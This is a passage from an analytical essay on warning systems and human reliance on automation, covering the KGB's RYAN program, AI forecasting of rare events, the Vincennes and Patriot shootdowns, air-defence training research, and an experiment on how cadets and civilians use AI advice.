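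Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, uses East German files to reconstruct the five groups of signs. Officers were to look for changes in politicians' routines, military alerts, activity by Western intelligence services, civil defence measures such as blood drives, and economic oddities such as money moving to neutral countries or farmers slaughtering livestock. The East German list eventually had 292 signs, and the service could cover 226 of them at least in part.

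A sign is useful only if it appears more often before an attack than at other times. The KGB could have counted how often blood drives or base alerts occurred in ordinary fortnights, and so estimated how many false alarms each sign was likely to produce. The order to report even when nothing had happened made sense for this purpose, because a proper count includes the quiet fortnights. But nobody could count how often each sign appears before a nuclear attack.

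With 292 signs to watch for, a diligent officer would nearly always have something to send, even in an ordinary fortnight. If each sign had a 5% chance of turning up in that time (an invented figure), about 15 would turn up on average.

Signs that share a cause are also easy to count twice. Suppose that the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000 and that an officer sees five signs, each three times as likely before an attack as otherwise. If the signs are independent, together they multiply the odds of an attack by 243, which raises the chance to about 1 in 40. But if a single military exercise produced all five, they provide no more evidence than one sign, and the chance is only about 1 in 3,300. A program that adds up signs without accounting for shared causes will therefore give its strongest warnings during large exercises.

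Some people inside the program saw these problems. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records that Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, discussed them with his East German counterparts in Berlin in August 1984. Shapkin warned against being deceived by a large number of signs. He also pointed out that about a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a real attack might not produce many of the signs on the list. He wanted to keep only signs of steps that a surprise attack would require. His reasoning was good, but none of them had seen such an attack.

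### Reporting to fit the list

The Advisory Board, drawing partly on Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer in London who later defected to Britain, describes how the London office answered Moscow's demands. In March 1984 an officer forwarded a report on a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, a base in southern England. The office had found the story in a British newspaper, but it reached Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message that month after listening to a BBC report. Someone also reported a local campaign for blood donors, because blood drives were on the list.

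Moscow praised the blood donor report as especially interesting. The praise was poor feedback because officers could learn from it only that reports matching the list pleased headquarters. They could not learn whether the report was right about an attack or whether they had judged the evidence well.

Reports often arrived without context or a named source, so readers in Moscow could not easily discount a story that had come from a newspaper. Worried by what they read, they asked for more reports, which seemed to justify the worry. The Advisory Board called this "a self-reinforcing cycle". More officers would not have broken the cycle, because they would have worked from the same list and newspapers.

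Most of the London officers did not believe that an attack was imminent, and two of them told their chief so, but they kept forwarding whatever fitted the machine's premise. Having people in the team who could reject that premise did little good when their doubts stayed out of the reports. The office also often failed to send its fortnightly report, and Moscow had to remind it. Most of the missing reports would have been uneventful, and Moscow needed them to put the others in proportion.

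By August 1984 the KGB had a partial remedy. According to Wolf, it would give officers abroad tasks derived from the list instead of the list itself, to protect secrecy and avoid boilerplate answers. Officers who didn't know the exact wording of a sign couldn't copy it into a report, but the KGB still couldn't tell from this change whether the sign meant anything.

The alarm faded anyway. The Advisory Board thought this was partly because the attack Moscow had expected for more than two years had not come, and partly because the leaders most suspicious of the United States had died or lost their posts. So people did eventually learn from the lack of an attack, though very slowly. RYAN continued until 1991, when Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, cancelled it. Colom Piella quotes him as saying that by the end it produced regular reports that nobody meant to drop nuclear bombs on the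 Soviet Union in the next few days. Those reports were all correct, but a useless program could have produced them just as easily.

### How close did the war scare come to war?

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The Advisory Board lists unusual Soviet reactions: aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, other flights stopped from 4 to 10 November, helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and some aircraft were ready to take off within 30 minutes. The Board had little doubt that the Soviets were genuinely worried, but found the depth of the worry "difficult to gauge". American intelligence detected no large-scale preparations for war.

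The National Security Archive, which spent twelve years getting the report released, takes it as evidence that the war scare was real. But according to the Archive, the CIA judged in a December 1983 analysis that Moscow was exaggerating the danger and did not expect a military confrontation soon.

More recent work with archives from the former Soviet bloc has favoured the sceptics. Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argues that Soviet leaders never believed the exercise concealed an attack and never considered striking first. In July 1981, for instance, Andropov told the head of the East German secret police that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". Miles describes RYAN as a fledgling research project in 1983. Colom Piella agrees, and thinks Gordievsky and then the Americans confused two different computers.

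| Question | Advisory Board | Colom Piella |
|---|---|---|
| What was the model of national power? | The core of RYAN | Probably a separate system at the defence ministry |
| Was RYAN working in November 1983? | Yes, the model had run since 1979 | No, it was still a research project |
| What happened to it after mid-1984? | It lost urgency | It grew, and may only then have started operating |
| Did it raise the alarm over Able Archer? | It probably added to Soviet fears | No |

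The documents support the sceptics' view of the computer. In October 1983, a month before the exercise, the KGB's Vladimir Kryuchkov told allied services that his staff had filled seven folders with indicators but had not decided how to select or weigh them. The KGB's catalogue of signs in the Wilson Center Digital Archive dates from November 1984. Wolf's note shows the KGB creating a new division for RYAN only in July 1984, with 300 posts set aside across the organisation. No one has found the urgent telegram that Gordievsky said he received during the exercise.

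But officers were collecting signs well before then, since the orders of February 1983 are authentic. Alarming reports could reach Moscow without a finished computer. Colom Piella also accepts that nobody has satisfactorily explained some strange military movements. Most likely, some Soviet officials were frightened and some units took precautions, but RYAN's computer had little to do with either. That would be well short of the brink of war, although the Soviet archives that could settle the question remain closed.

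Reviewing Miles's work in *Article Review 1024*, Torigian (2021) accepts that Able Archer was not a crisis but doubts that we can infer much from this about how safe the world was. The exercise took place every year and Soviet observers knew what to expect, so it was a mild provocation, and a stronger one might have ended differently. Torigian also notes that President Reagan's belief in a Soviet war scare helped lead him to seek steadier relations with Moscow. If Miles is right, there was no near miss, but Reagan still drew a useful lesson from believing there had been one.

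American analysts also had trouble judging a rare event. Two official estimates in 1984 stated with great confidence that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of war. The Advisory Board disagreed, but objected most to the analysts' habit of settling on one answer. It wanted them to list each plausible explanation and weigh both how likely it was and how much harm would come from wrongly rejecting it. For example, analysts might have judged it 80% likely that Soviet talk of war was propaganda and 20% likely that the fear was real, but that wrongly dismissing real fear would do fifty times as much harm as wrongly dismissing propaganda. Multiplying likelihood by harm gives 0.8 for propaganda and 10 for real fear, so the less likely explanation would deserve more attention.

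This method needs no outcomes, which makes it attractive for rare events. But the KGB could have used it to justify RYAN, since even a tiny chance of an American first strike carries a huge weight. The calculation therefore also has to include the harm of wrongly accepting an explanation. For the Americans, that might have meant cancelling an exercise unnecessarily, but for the Soviets it could have meant starting a nuclear war.

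### Raven Sentry and frequent attacks

Raven Sentry had a much easier event to predict. In *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, a joint report by American and British research groups, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) cite the program's predictions of Taliban attacks as a demonstration of what AI can offer forecasters. They give no accuracy figure with that claim, so it is weak evidence of how well the program worked. The program can still illustrate how much more a team can learn when the event it watches for keeps happening.

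A hypothetical program forecasts attacks in each of 50 districts every week, and about five districts are attacked each week. After ten weeks, the team has 500 forecasts and about 50 attacks. The results might look like this.

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 30 | 45 |
| No warning | 20 | 405 |

With these invented numbers, analysts could settle most of the questions that RYAN's staff could only argue about, because RYAN's version of the table would still have had nothing in the attack column after ten years. The program caught 60% of attacks, and 40% of its warnings were right, compared with 10% for random warnings. Engineers could adjust the weights and see within weeks whether the new ones did better. Analysts could look at the 20 misses and perhaps find that most were in one province where little information came in. They would then know to trust their own sources there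 and the program elsewhere, which is calibrated reliance.

Frequent outcomes can mislead too. If soldiers reinforce a district after a warning and the attackers stay away, the team will record a false alarm even though it prevented an attack. Training the machine on such records without correcting them would teach it to stop giving its best warnings. The team can reduce this problem by noting every time someone acts on a warning and scoring those cases separately. Insurgents may also change their methods once they notice that soldiers are waiting for them, so last year's accuracy may not hold this year.

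### Is feedback the reason?

Feedback may not explain the difference between the two programs, because they differed in almost everything else as well. About forty years of progress in computing separate them. According to Colom Piella, RYAN's builders struggled with software, with processing large amounts of data and with finding qualified staff. Some of those problems would have crippled the program even if it had been predicting something with frequent outcomes to learn from, such as the weather.

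The two programs were also looking for different things. A raid on a district centre requires moving fighters and weapons, and people nearby may notice some of this. A handful of leaders could decide to launch a nuclear attack and tell almost no one. Politics mattered too, because the London officers' superiors had already announced that the danger was real. More outcomes to check the warnings against might have embarrassed those superiors, but it might still not have been safe to contradict them.

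A fairer test would keep the program's analysts, computer and enemy the same and change only how often the predicted event happens. In Afghanistan, for example, the Taliban carried out many attacks but took over the country only once in those years, in August 2021. A record of several hundred raids could help a team practice predicting the next one, but it would be much poorer practice for predicting a government's collapse because it would include no past cases of one.

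### Can AI forecast rare political events?

In April 2025 Balakrishnan and colleagues found no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. The main reasons they gave were that such events are rare and the records of them patchy, and that many depend on individuals' decisions, which can be impulsive. They expected AI to be more useful for tracking signs of risk and for quickly setting out what might follow a shock. They reported claims that a commercial system had predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but one success is weak evidence unless we also know how many invasions the system predicted that did not happen.

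AI has improved quickly at general forecasting since then. Earlier tests, reviewed in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), found language models well behind expert human forecasters. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in spring 2025.

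Nobody seems to have tested directly whether this skill carries over to rare events. It might, because much of forecasting consists of finding the relevant facts, starting from a sensible base rate and not overreacting to the news, and these habits should help with any question. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that training on large and varied sets of questions could produce general forecasting ability. But the paper also lists the scarcity of similar past events as an obstacle, which varied questions don't remove.

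Ordinary forecasting contests are poor tests of how well someone estimates small probabilities. If one forecaster gives a war a 1% chance and another gives it 0.1%, they will get almost the same score if there is no war, despite the tenfold difference between their estimates. An evaluator could tell them apart by asking about many unlikely events, such as coups and border clashes, and counting how many happen. As with exercises without a failure, it would take about 300 independent questions with no events to reject an estimate of 1% as too high, and about 3,000 to reject one of 0.1%. Even then, the result would hold only for the average question in the set, so a model could be right about coups in general and badly wrong about nuclear war.

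Language models have often read about how past crises ended, which makes those crises a poor test even if using them seems quicker. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* discusses evidence that telling a model to pretend not to know the outcome does not reliably make it reason as if it didn't. The problem is probably worst for rare events, because a war gets far more coverage than a month in which nothing happened. A fair test needs a crisis that began after the model's training data ended, and there are few of those.

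The paper therefore looks at whether models can reason coherently during a crisis, using only the partial and unreliable information available at each point. This is closer to process feedback, since a reader can judge the reasoning before the outcome is known. It might also reveal whether models change their forecasts too little when given new evidence, as they usually did in an earlier study the paper cites. This does little harm on questions where the news seldom matters much, but a warning team needs a forecaster that can move from one in a thousand to an even chance in a day, and back the next day if the evidence turns out to be only a newspaper story.

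## Air-defence crews after the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns

The crew of a warship or missile battery has minutes or even seconds to decide whether an approaching aircraft is hostile, and it can open fire itself. Unlike a missile warning crew, it gets daily practice with real aircraft, but nearly all are harmless and it may never face an attack. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an airliner after misreading a computer that was tracking it correctly. American Patriot crews destroyed two friendly jets in 2003 after believing incorrect information from their computers.

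### A climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The ship's Aegis system combined radar with computers that identified and tracked aircraft. The computers recorded their data on magnetic tape, so investigators could later compare it with what the crew had believed.

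Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* summarises the tapes. The airliner took off at 10:17, kept a nearly constant heading and climbed steadily while gradually gaining speed. Its transponder, which identifies an aircraft to radar, sent the same code throughout. Data from another American ship, the USS Sides, confirmed the flight path and the code.

The crew of the Vincennes mistook an airliner for an F-14 fighter. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, they misread the computer's data on altitude, speed and bearing, and concluded that the aircraft was descending at fighter speed for a possible attack. About seven minutes after the airliner took off, Captain Will Rogers ordered the crew to fire two missiles, which destroyed it nine miles from the ship and killed all 290 people on board.

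Rear Admiral William Fogarty completed the official inquiry, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), in less than four weeks. By then, Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had wrongly announced that the aircraft was flying at more than 500 miles an hour, diving, and outside its usual air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's account with Fogarty's findings that the airliner was flying at 400 to 475 miles an hour, climbing, and inside the corridor.

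According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe later said that Rogers thought he needed clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the fight, and never received it. Rogers was therefore treating the aircraft as hostile until someone showed otherwise. Some extra suspicion was reasonable during a gun battle. The aircraft's steady climb should have reduced that suspicion, but the crew believed it was descending.

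### Two friendly jets

The Patriot is a ground-based missile system that the US Army has used since 1984. Its radar tracks objects and its computer classifies each one, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot's computer classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules allowed crews to fire at such a missile in self-defence. Hawley (2007) writes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the crew had less than ten seconds to decide. They accepted the classification, and the Patriot destroyed the jet.

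Some commanders then wanted a second look before their Patriots fired. They left the computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could launch until someone made a launcher ready. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. According to his *Patriot Wars* (2017), electromagnetic interference on 2 April made the system show a ballistic missile where there was none. The tactical director, who coordinated several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.

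The Patriot missile flew towards the false target and switched on its own seeker, which found a US Navy F-18 instead of a ballistic missile. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft. His earlier paper said only that the system misclassified the F-18 as a ballistic missile. The difference matters for training because, in the later account, skill at recognising friendly jets would not have helped a crew who were not looking at one. To prevent the accident, they would have had to doubt that the ballistic missile was real.

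| | Iran Air 655 | Tornado | F-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the machine showed | A climbing aircraft | An anti-radiation missile | A ballistic missile |
| What the crew believed | A descending fighter | An anti-radiation missile | A ballistic missile |
| What was really there | A climbing airliner | A friendly jet | A friendly jet and no missile |

Crews need to know which of the machine's outputs to rely on. A plain altitude reading, for example, may deserve more trust than the computer's conclusion about what an object is. Telling crews to trust the machine more in general might have saved the airliner but would not have saved the jets, and telling them to trust it less could have the reverse effect.

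An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that he had enough evidence to abort the engagement after the missile launched. Hawley thought this was hindsight and that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### What the 18% figure means

American Patriot units fired on targets 11 times during the invasion. Nine engagements succeeded against ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. Hawley's often-quoted figure that 18% of engagements were fratricides (attacks on one's own side) comes from those two out of 11.

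With so few engagements, the underlying rate is very uncertain, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. The figure is the share of shots that hit friendly aircraft, which is more useful to a crew about to fire than the chance that a Patriot would shoot down any particular friendly aircraft. That chance was far lower, because most flew past safely. Like the share of alarms that are real, the share of shots that hit friendly aircraft depends on the base rate, so it would be higher for the same system on a day when the enemy launched few missiles.

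### From operators to supervisors

The Army did not intend its crews to rely on automatic mode, and its first guidance was to leave it off. An engineer told Hawley that the designers had adapted the mode's rules from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, a mistaken launch would have been a minor concern. Patriot worked lower down, in crowded skies where identification was much harder. Early studies found that the rules handled unusual or ambiguous cases too unreliably for use against aircraft.

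In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an engagement. The Army was proud of the results, and anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft did not make it more cautious. Over the following years, it put less experienced people in the crews and gave them less training.

In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning that this would end badly. After the 2003 shootdowns, he says, a member of the investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". This is Hawley's own account of his foresight, and it is easier to predict that automation will cause trouble than to say where or when. But he relied on more than general principles. In his 2007 paper he writes that several operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying objects, and that this information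 was never included in operator training. Crews learned instead to react quickly and trust the system without question.

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how the shootdowns had become almost inevitable. He described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that automation had changed the job without anyone redesigning it. Operators who had once identified and engaged targets themselves now supervised a computer that did this, and had to step in when it was wrong. Supervising requires more knowledge than the old job, not less as the Army had assumed, because the supervisor has to understand both the air battle and how the computer reaches its conclusions.

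Hawley concluded that an automated system supervised by a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice. His explanation fits the evidence well, but it comes from a case study of two accidents. We cannot tell from it whether better training would have been enough for a crew with under ten seconds to decide.

### Routine and adaptive expertise

Routine expertise is the skill needed for normal operations, while adaptive expertise is the ability to handle situations that don't usually arise in them. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, argue that adaptive expertise has to build on routine expertise, since a crew still struggling with the controls has no attention left for an odd-looking track.

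Patriot crews practised air battles much as they practised setting up their equipment, by repeating a fixed sequence until they made no errors. The Army's board of inquiry criticised this as "rote drills". A crew could pass every task and still not understand the battle, but passing gave crews and commanders the impression that they were ready for combat.

The drills had the advantage of being quick to teach. The table shows Hawley and colleagues' 2006 estimates of how long people trained before they qualified for the job.

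| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot control officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot control officer | At least 31 months |
| US en route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months |

Hawley and colleagues also cite an estimate that learning a complex skill takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work. They do not claim that the Israelis or the air traffic controllers have found the right length of training, and they give no evidence that Israeli crews make fewer mistakes. The controllers are also an imperfect comparison, because a trainee controller spends two to three years directing real traffic beside an experienced one and sees every day how decisions turn out. A Patriot trainee could spend the same time at a console without seeing an attack, so extra months would help only if they included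 useful practice.

In their view, useful practice is deliberate practice, in which trainees work on a particular weakness under a coach who explains what went wrong and why. Letting a crew play through a scenario unsupervised does not count. They also warn that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because the trainees recognise it and start playing to win.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended in 2004 that crews train on confusing scenarios with surprises nobody had briefed them on. Hawley and colleagues agreed but warned that if trainers simply add the 2003 accidents to the programme, crews will learn to recognise those two accidents, and responding to them will become another routine. Airlines have the same difficulty with simulator surprises. The accidents have to serve as examples of a wider class of failure.

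To supervise a machine that sometimes errs, operators need to know how reliable it is, what causes its errors, and in which situations those causes arise. For Patriot, this might mean showing a crew how interference can create a false missile, then having them look for other signs of interference in unfamiliar scenarios. But the Army would first have to find the system's weaknesses by testing it until it failed, and then tell the crews about them. Hawley and colleagues were not sure that even well-prepared operators could learn to judge when to trust the system, and called for experiments to find out.

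Automation can also make the skill harder to acquire. In a manual system, people start with easy tasks and work up. An automated system may do all the easy tasks and leave only the hardest, which a beginner cannot handle. The computer also filters the information on the screen, so a new operator may never see the raw patterns that an older colleague learned from. Hawley and colleagues therefore ask, but do not answer, whether trainees should begin on a less automated version.

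### What the Army changed

Hawley's laboratory made two main recommendations in 2004. The Army should redesign the operators' role so that people really made the firing decisions, and it should require more expertise of crews. The Army made more progress on the first recommendation.

After the F-18 accident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft but left little defence against ballistic missiles, which could land before permission arrived. The Patriots did not fire again during the invasion, and Hawley notes that, luckily, there were no more missiles to stop. Engineers later added a feature called Weapon Safe, which he describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). It keeps the launchers ready but requires an operator's explicit consent before the system engages a target. Making a launcher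 ready therefore no longer causes it to fire, as it did for the tactical director. Weapon Safe alone would not have saved the Tornado if the crew had consented to a wrong classification.

In 2006 the Army tested new software intended partly to correct the problems of 2003. Hawley's team watched the test unit prepare and saw it complete its training events without reaching the performance goals. During the test, simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". So the new software had not solved the problem for crews the Army had trained in the old way.

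His team then worked with the Air Defense School on a demonstration of deliberate practice, in which experienced operators coached soldiers from a working Patriot unit. Hawley reports good results but gives no figures. Units could then buy the additional training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which his team considered the most important part. The Army also kept moving people to new posts before they had time to become experts.

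By 2017 the Army had accepted that the system is not always right. Training included incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught students how to query a classification. But the courses were not much longer, and Hawley wrote that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when crews faced something they had not trained for. These errors are what one would expect if the Army had added the 2003 accidents to routine training without building adaptive expertise.

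Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers and asked them to rank eight problems by how badly each could harm a mission. On a scale where 8 is worst, an incomplete understanding of how the system works averaged 6.9, while automation bias averaged 3.0, the second lowest. Training may have reduced automation bias, or people who do not know a system's limits may be unable to tell when they are trusting it too much. The second explanation fits the interviews, in which warrant officers who specialised in the system's technical side worried more about automation bias than others did. But the groups were too small for a statistical comparison, and soldiers' opinions about a problem are weaker evidence than measurements of it.

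### The Navy's training research

Hawley and colleagues took some of their ideas from the US Navy, which had faced similar questions after the Vincennes. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris explain in *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer* that the Navy's program on Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) grew out of that shootdown and the attack on the USS Stark. The Stark, a frigate, had failed to stop two Iraqi missiles in 1987. The program therefore had to help crews avoid both false alarms and misses.

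Stress exposure training begins by teaching sailors what stress does to their bodies, their thinking and their teamwork. They learn ways to counter it and practise them in gradually more stressful scenarios. In one lesson, a supervisor loses a data link and shouts at the team, who become upset and start waiting for instructions. In a second version, he relaxes his neck muscles, tells himself he can handle it and asks the others what has happened. He learns that someone changed a frequency, and he fixes the link.

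In team self-correction, a crew reviews its own performance. Observers note examples of members doing well or badly at exchanging information, speaking clearly, backing each other up, and taking the lead. An instructor guides the first discussion. The crew's commander leads the next one, and members have to recall specific moments when they did well or badly.

Scenarios built around planned events make these reviews possible without a real attack. The designers decide beforehand that a particular aircraft will appear at a particular minute, and they list what a good team should do. Observers then know when to watch and what to look for, and everyone can discuss how the team handled the event, whether or not it ended well.

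Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, give an example close to the Vincennes case. The rules may require a crew to check that an approaching aircraft has left its own country's airspace before warning it. In the Persian Gulf, the aircraft may already be close enough to fire by then. Inexperienced officers often mishandle this situation, so an instructor can pause a replay at that moment and let the crew plan what to do next time.

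The program also produced a decision aid for the two most senior people on the team, the commanding officer and the tactical action officer. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues describe it in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System*. They designed it around how experienced officers reason, by recognising familiar patterns and looking for an explanation that fits the evidence. It ranked the most urgent aircraft and showed each one's history, with the evidence for treating it as friendly, neutral or a threat. Showing the history was a sensible response to the Vincennes crew's mistaking a climbing airliner for a descending fighter.

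### The final TADMUS experiment

Earlier studies had tested the training and the aid separately. *Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision* (Johnston, Fiore and colleagues, 2002) reports the last experiment, which combined them. The participants were 96 Navy officers in 16 teams of six. Eight teams received the training and the aid, while eight control teams used the ordinary simulator. The researchers could not assign teams at random, but they tried to keep either group from having too many officers of one specialty.

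The full set of TADMUS courses would have taken about twelve and a half hours. The researchers prioritised decision making and teamwork over stress management, so the experiment is weak evidence about stress exposure training. The trained teams spent two and a half hours on a computer course in decision making, half an hour on teamwork, and another two and a half hours on practice scenarios and debriefings. The two senior officers also had a 45-minute lesson on the aid. Every team then faced four 30-minute air-defence scenarios set in the Gulf.

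A rater scored the teams' teamwork from recordings without knowing which teams had been trained. The trained teams did significantly better at exchanging information, communicating and showing leadership. They also scored higher on supporting each other, but that difference could more easily have been chance (p < 0.09).

The second measure combined performance with effort. After each scenario, the officers rated how demanding it had been. The researchers put these ratings and the team's performance on a common scale, with zero as the average and one standard deviation as the unit, and calculated

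efficiency = (performance − workload) / √2

A positive score means a team did better than its workload would suggest. For example, a team with average performance and a workload one standard deviation below average would score 0.71.

| Average efficiency | Training and aid | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Two senior officers | 0.20 | −0.32 |
| Four other members | −0.05 | 0.08 |
| Detecting and identifying aircraft | 0.04 | −0.08 |
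| Planning and carrying out a response | 0.12 | −0.16 |
| Correct actions on time | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| Correct actions, but late | 0.14 | −0.18 |

The benefit went mainly to the senior officers, who had the aid. All six members of a team shared one performance score, so the difference between the senior officers and their teammates can only come from their workload ratings. By the formula, the senior officers' workload relative to their teammates' was about 0.9 standard deviations lower in the trained teams than in the control teams. That is a large difference, and it could matter a great deal to an officer in a gun battle. It is not evidence that those officers made better decisions, although Johnston and colleagues cite a separate analysis of the experiment that found better decision making.

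The largest gain was in late actions, which the researchers interpret as teams taking more time and doing better. A late but correct action can still help when an airliner is several minutes away, but it would not have helped the Patriot crew that had less than ten seconds.

Another reason for caution is that the efficiency analysis treated the senior officers and the others in each team as separate groups, giving 32 groups from 16 teams, although each pair shared a performance score. The trained teams also had an extra day and more coaching. Because the main comparison had no group with only the training or only the aid, it can't show which of them helped.

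The experiment addressed the problem on the Vincennes, where the crew misread good information under pressure. It included no condition in which the decision aid was wrong, so it could not show whether a trained team would have caught Patriot's mistakes. A crew that has learned to work smoothly with a helpful aid might even find it harder to reject the aid when it is wrong. The experiment could have tested this by giving some teams an aid that occasionally misclassified an aircraft and counting how often they noticed.

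### Does feedback on the process help?

TADMUS combined several methods, so its results cannot show how much the feedback contributed. Carroll, Padron and colleagues (2015), in *Effectiveness of Process Level Feedback at Training Tactical Decision Making*, tried to isolate the effect of feedback in two experiments for the US Marine Corps. They divided each decision into four steps: observing the important cues, understanding what they meant, choosing a response, and carrying it out. An instructor could then tell a trainee, for instance, that he had seen the right cues but misunderstood them.

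The first experiment used 42 men aged 18 to 30, nearly all without military training, who played infantry missions in a simulator. One group learned only how the missions had turned out, while the other also received feedback on the four steps. Before the tests, the researchers put participants under stress by having them either hold a hand in ice water or speak in public and do mental arithmetic. The group that received feedback on the steps improved significantly more, with a gain of 14% after about an hour and a half of training.

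However, that group had also studied the four steps beforehand, while the control group studied how to sort casualties, and the final score measured performance on those same four steps. Some of the gain may therefore have come from knowing what the examiners wanted to hear, which would be less useful in a real firefight.

The second experiment involved 30 sergeants on a course for Marine squad leaders, with an average of seven and a half years' service. Carroll and colleagues compared five who led squads and received process feedback with eight who led squads and received the usual feedback. On a written test of judgment, the five improved the most, but not significantly more than the eight. Each of the five had led only one scenario, with half as many decisions to discuss as in the laboratory, so a real effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

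In the control group, squad leaders who wore sensors that recorded their physical reactions unexpectedly improved more than those who had the same training without sensors. The researchers suspect that being monitored made them pay more attention. If so, part of the benefit of any new training method may come from trainees being observed during the study.

Two weeks later, seven sergeants from the process-feedback group led squads in a live field exercise. The three who had received the feedback performed one level higher on a five-level scale than the four who had only served as teammates. Nobody from the control group led a squad, so the difference may come only from practice at leading. The evidence that process feedback improves decisions is encouraging for beginners in a simulator but weak for experienced people in the field. Neither experiment involved an air-defence crew or required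 anyone to judge a machine's advice.

### Checking the training in combat

All the main TADMUS results and the clearest Marine results come from simulators. In the TADMUS scenarios, the aircraft followed fixed paths regardless of what the crew did. A real pilot may turn away after a warning, which is often how a crew learns that he meant no harm.

There have been too few engagements to tell whether crews trained in these ways make fewer mistakes in combat. Patriot crews fired in 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion and hit friendly aircraft in two of them. Later crews would need 37 engagements in a row without hitting a friendly aircraft, more than three times as many as in the whole invasion, to show with 95% confidence that they were doing better. With 48 engagements in all, the chance that both accidents would fall among the first 11 by luck alone would be just under 5%. Even then,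 the improvement might be due to Weapon Safe or to the Air Force's control over firing rather than to training.

In December 2024 the USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser like the Vincennes, mistakenly shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, though both aviators survived. A single accident does not show that the training has failed, because crews rightly hold their fire on ambiguous aircraft far more often than they shoot one down. If navies and armies systematically recorded each decision to hold fire, along with the machine's recommendation, crews would have many more real cases to learn from, although hardly any would involve an attack.

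## Experiments on how officers and the public use AI advice

The Vincennes crew misread their computer's correct output, and two Patriot crews accepted incorrect output from theirs. A few accidents can't show how often people make each mistake, or which people make it. In an experiment, researchers can deliberately make the machine give wrong output and record how hundreds of people respond.

### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

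In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public. The cadets took the test in May 2025. The civilians had taken it in 2022 in a much larger survey across nine countries, from which the researchers selected people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They first had five practice rounds with no time limit and were told immediately whether each answer was right. They then had ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft. Participants could see enough to work out the answer in the first five test rounds, but in the last five the picture completely hid one of the three features.

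For most questions, participants gave an answer, received advice from a supposed teammate, and could then change their answer. The survey described the teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. It randomized this description and, independently, whether the advice was right. The teammate described as extensively tested was therefore no more accurate than the one still undergoing testing, and about half of all the advice was wrong.

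| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer after advice (summary statistics) | 23% | 14% |
| Changed their answer after advice (comparison of advisers) | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of easy rounds where it was wrong (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
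| Rejected right AI advice, share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

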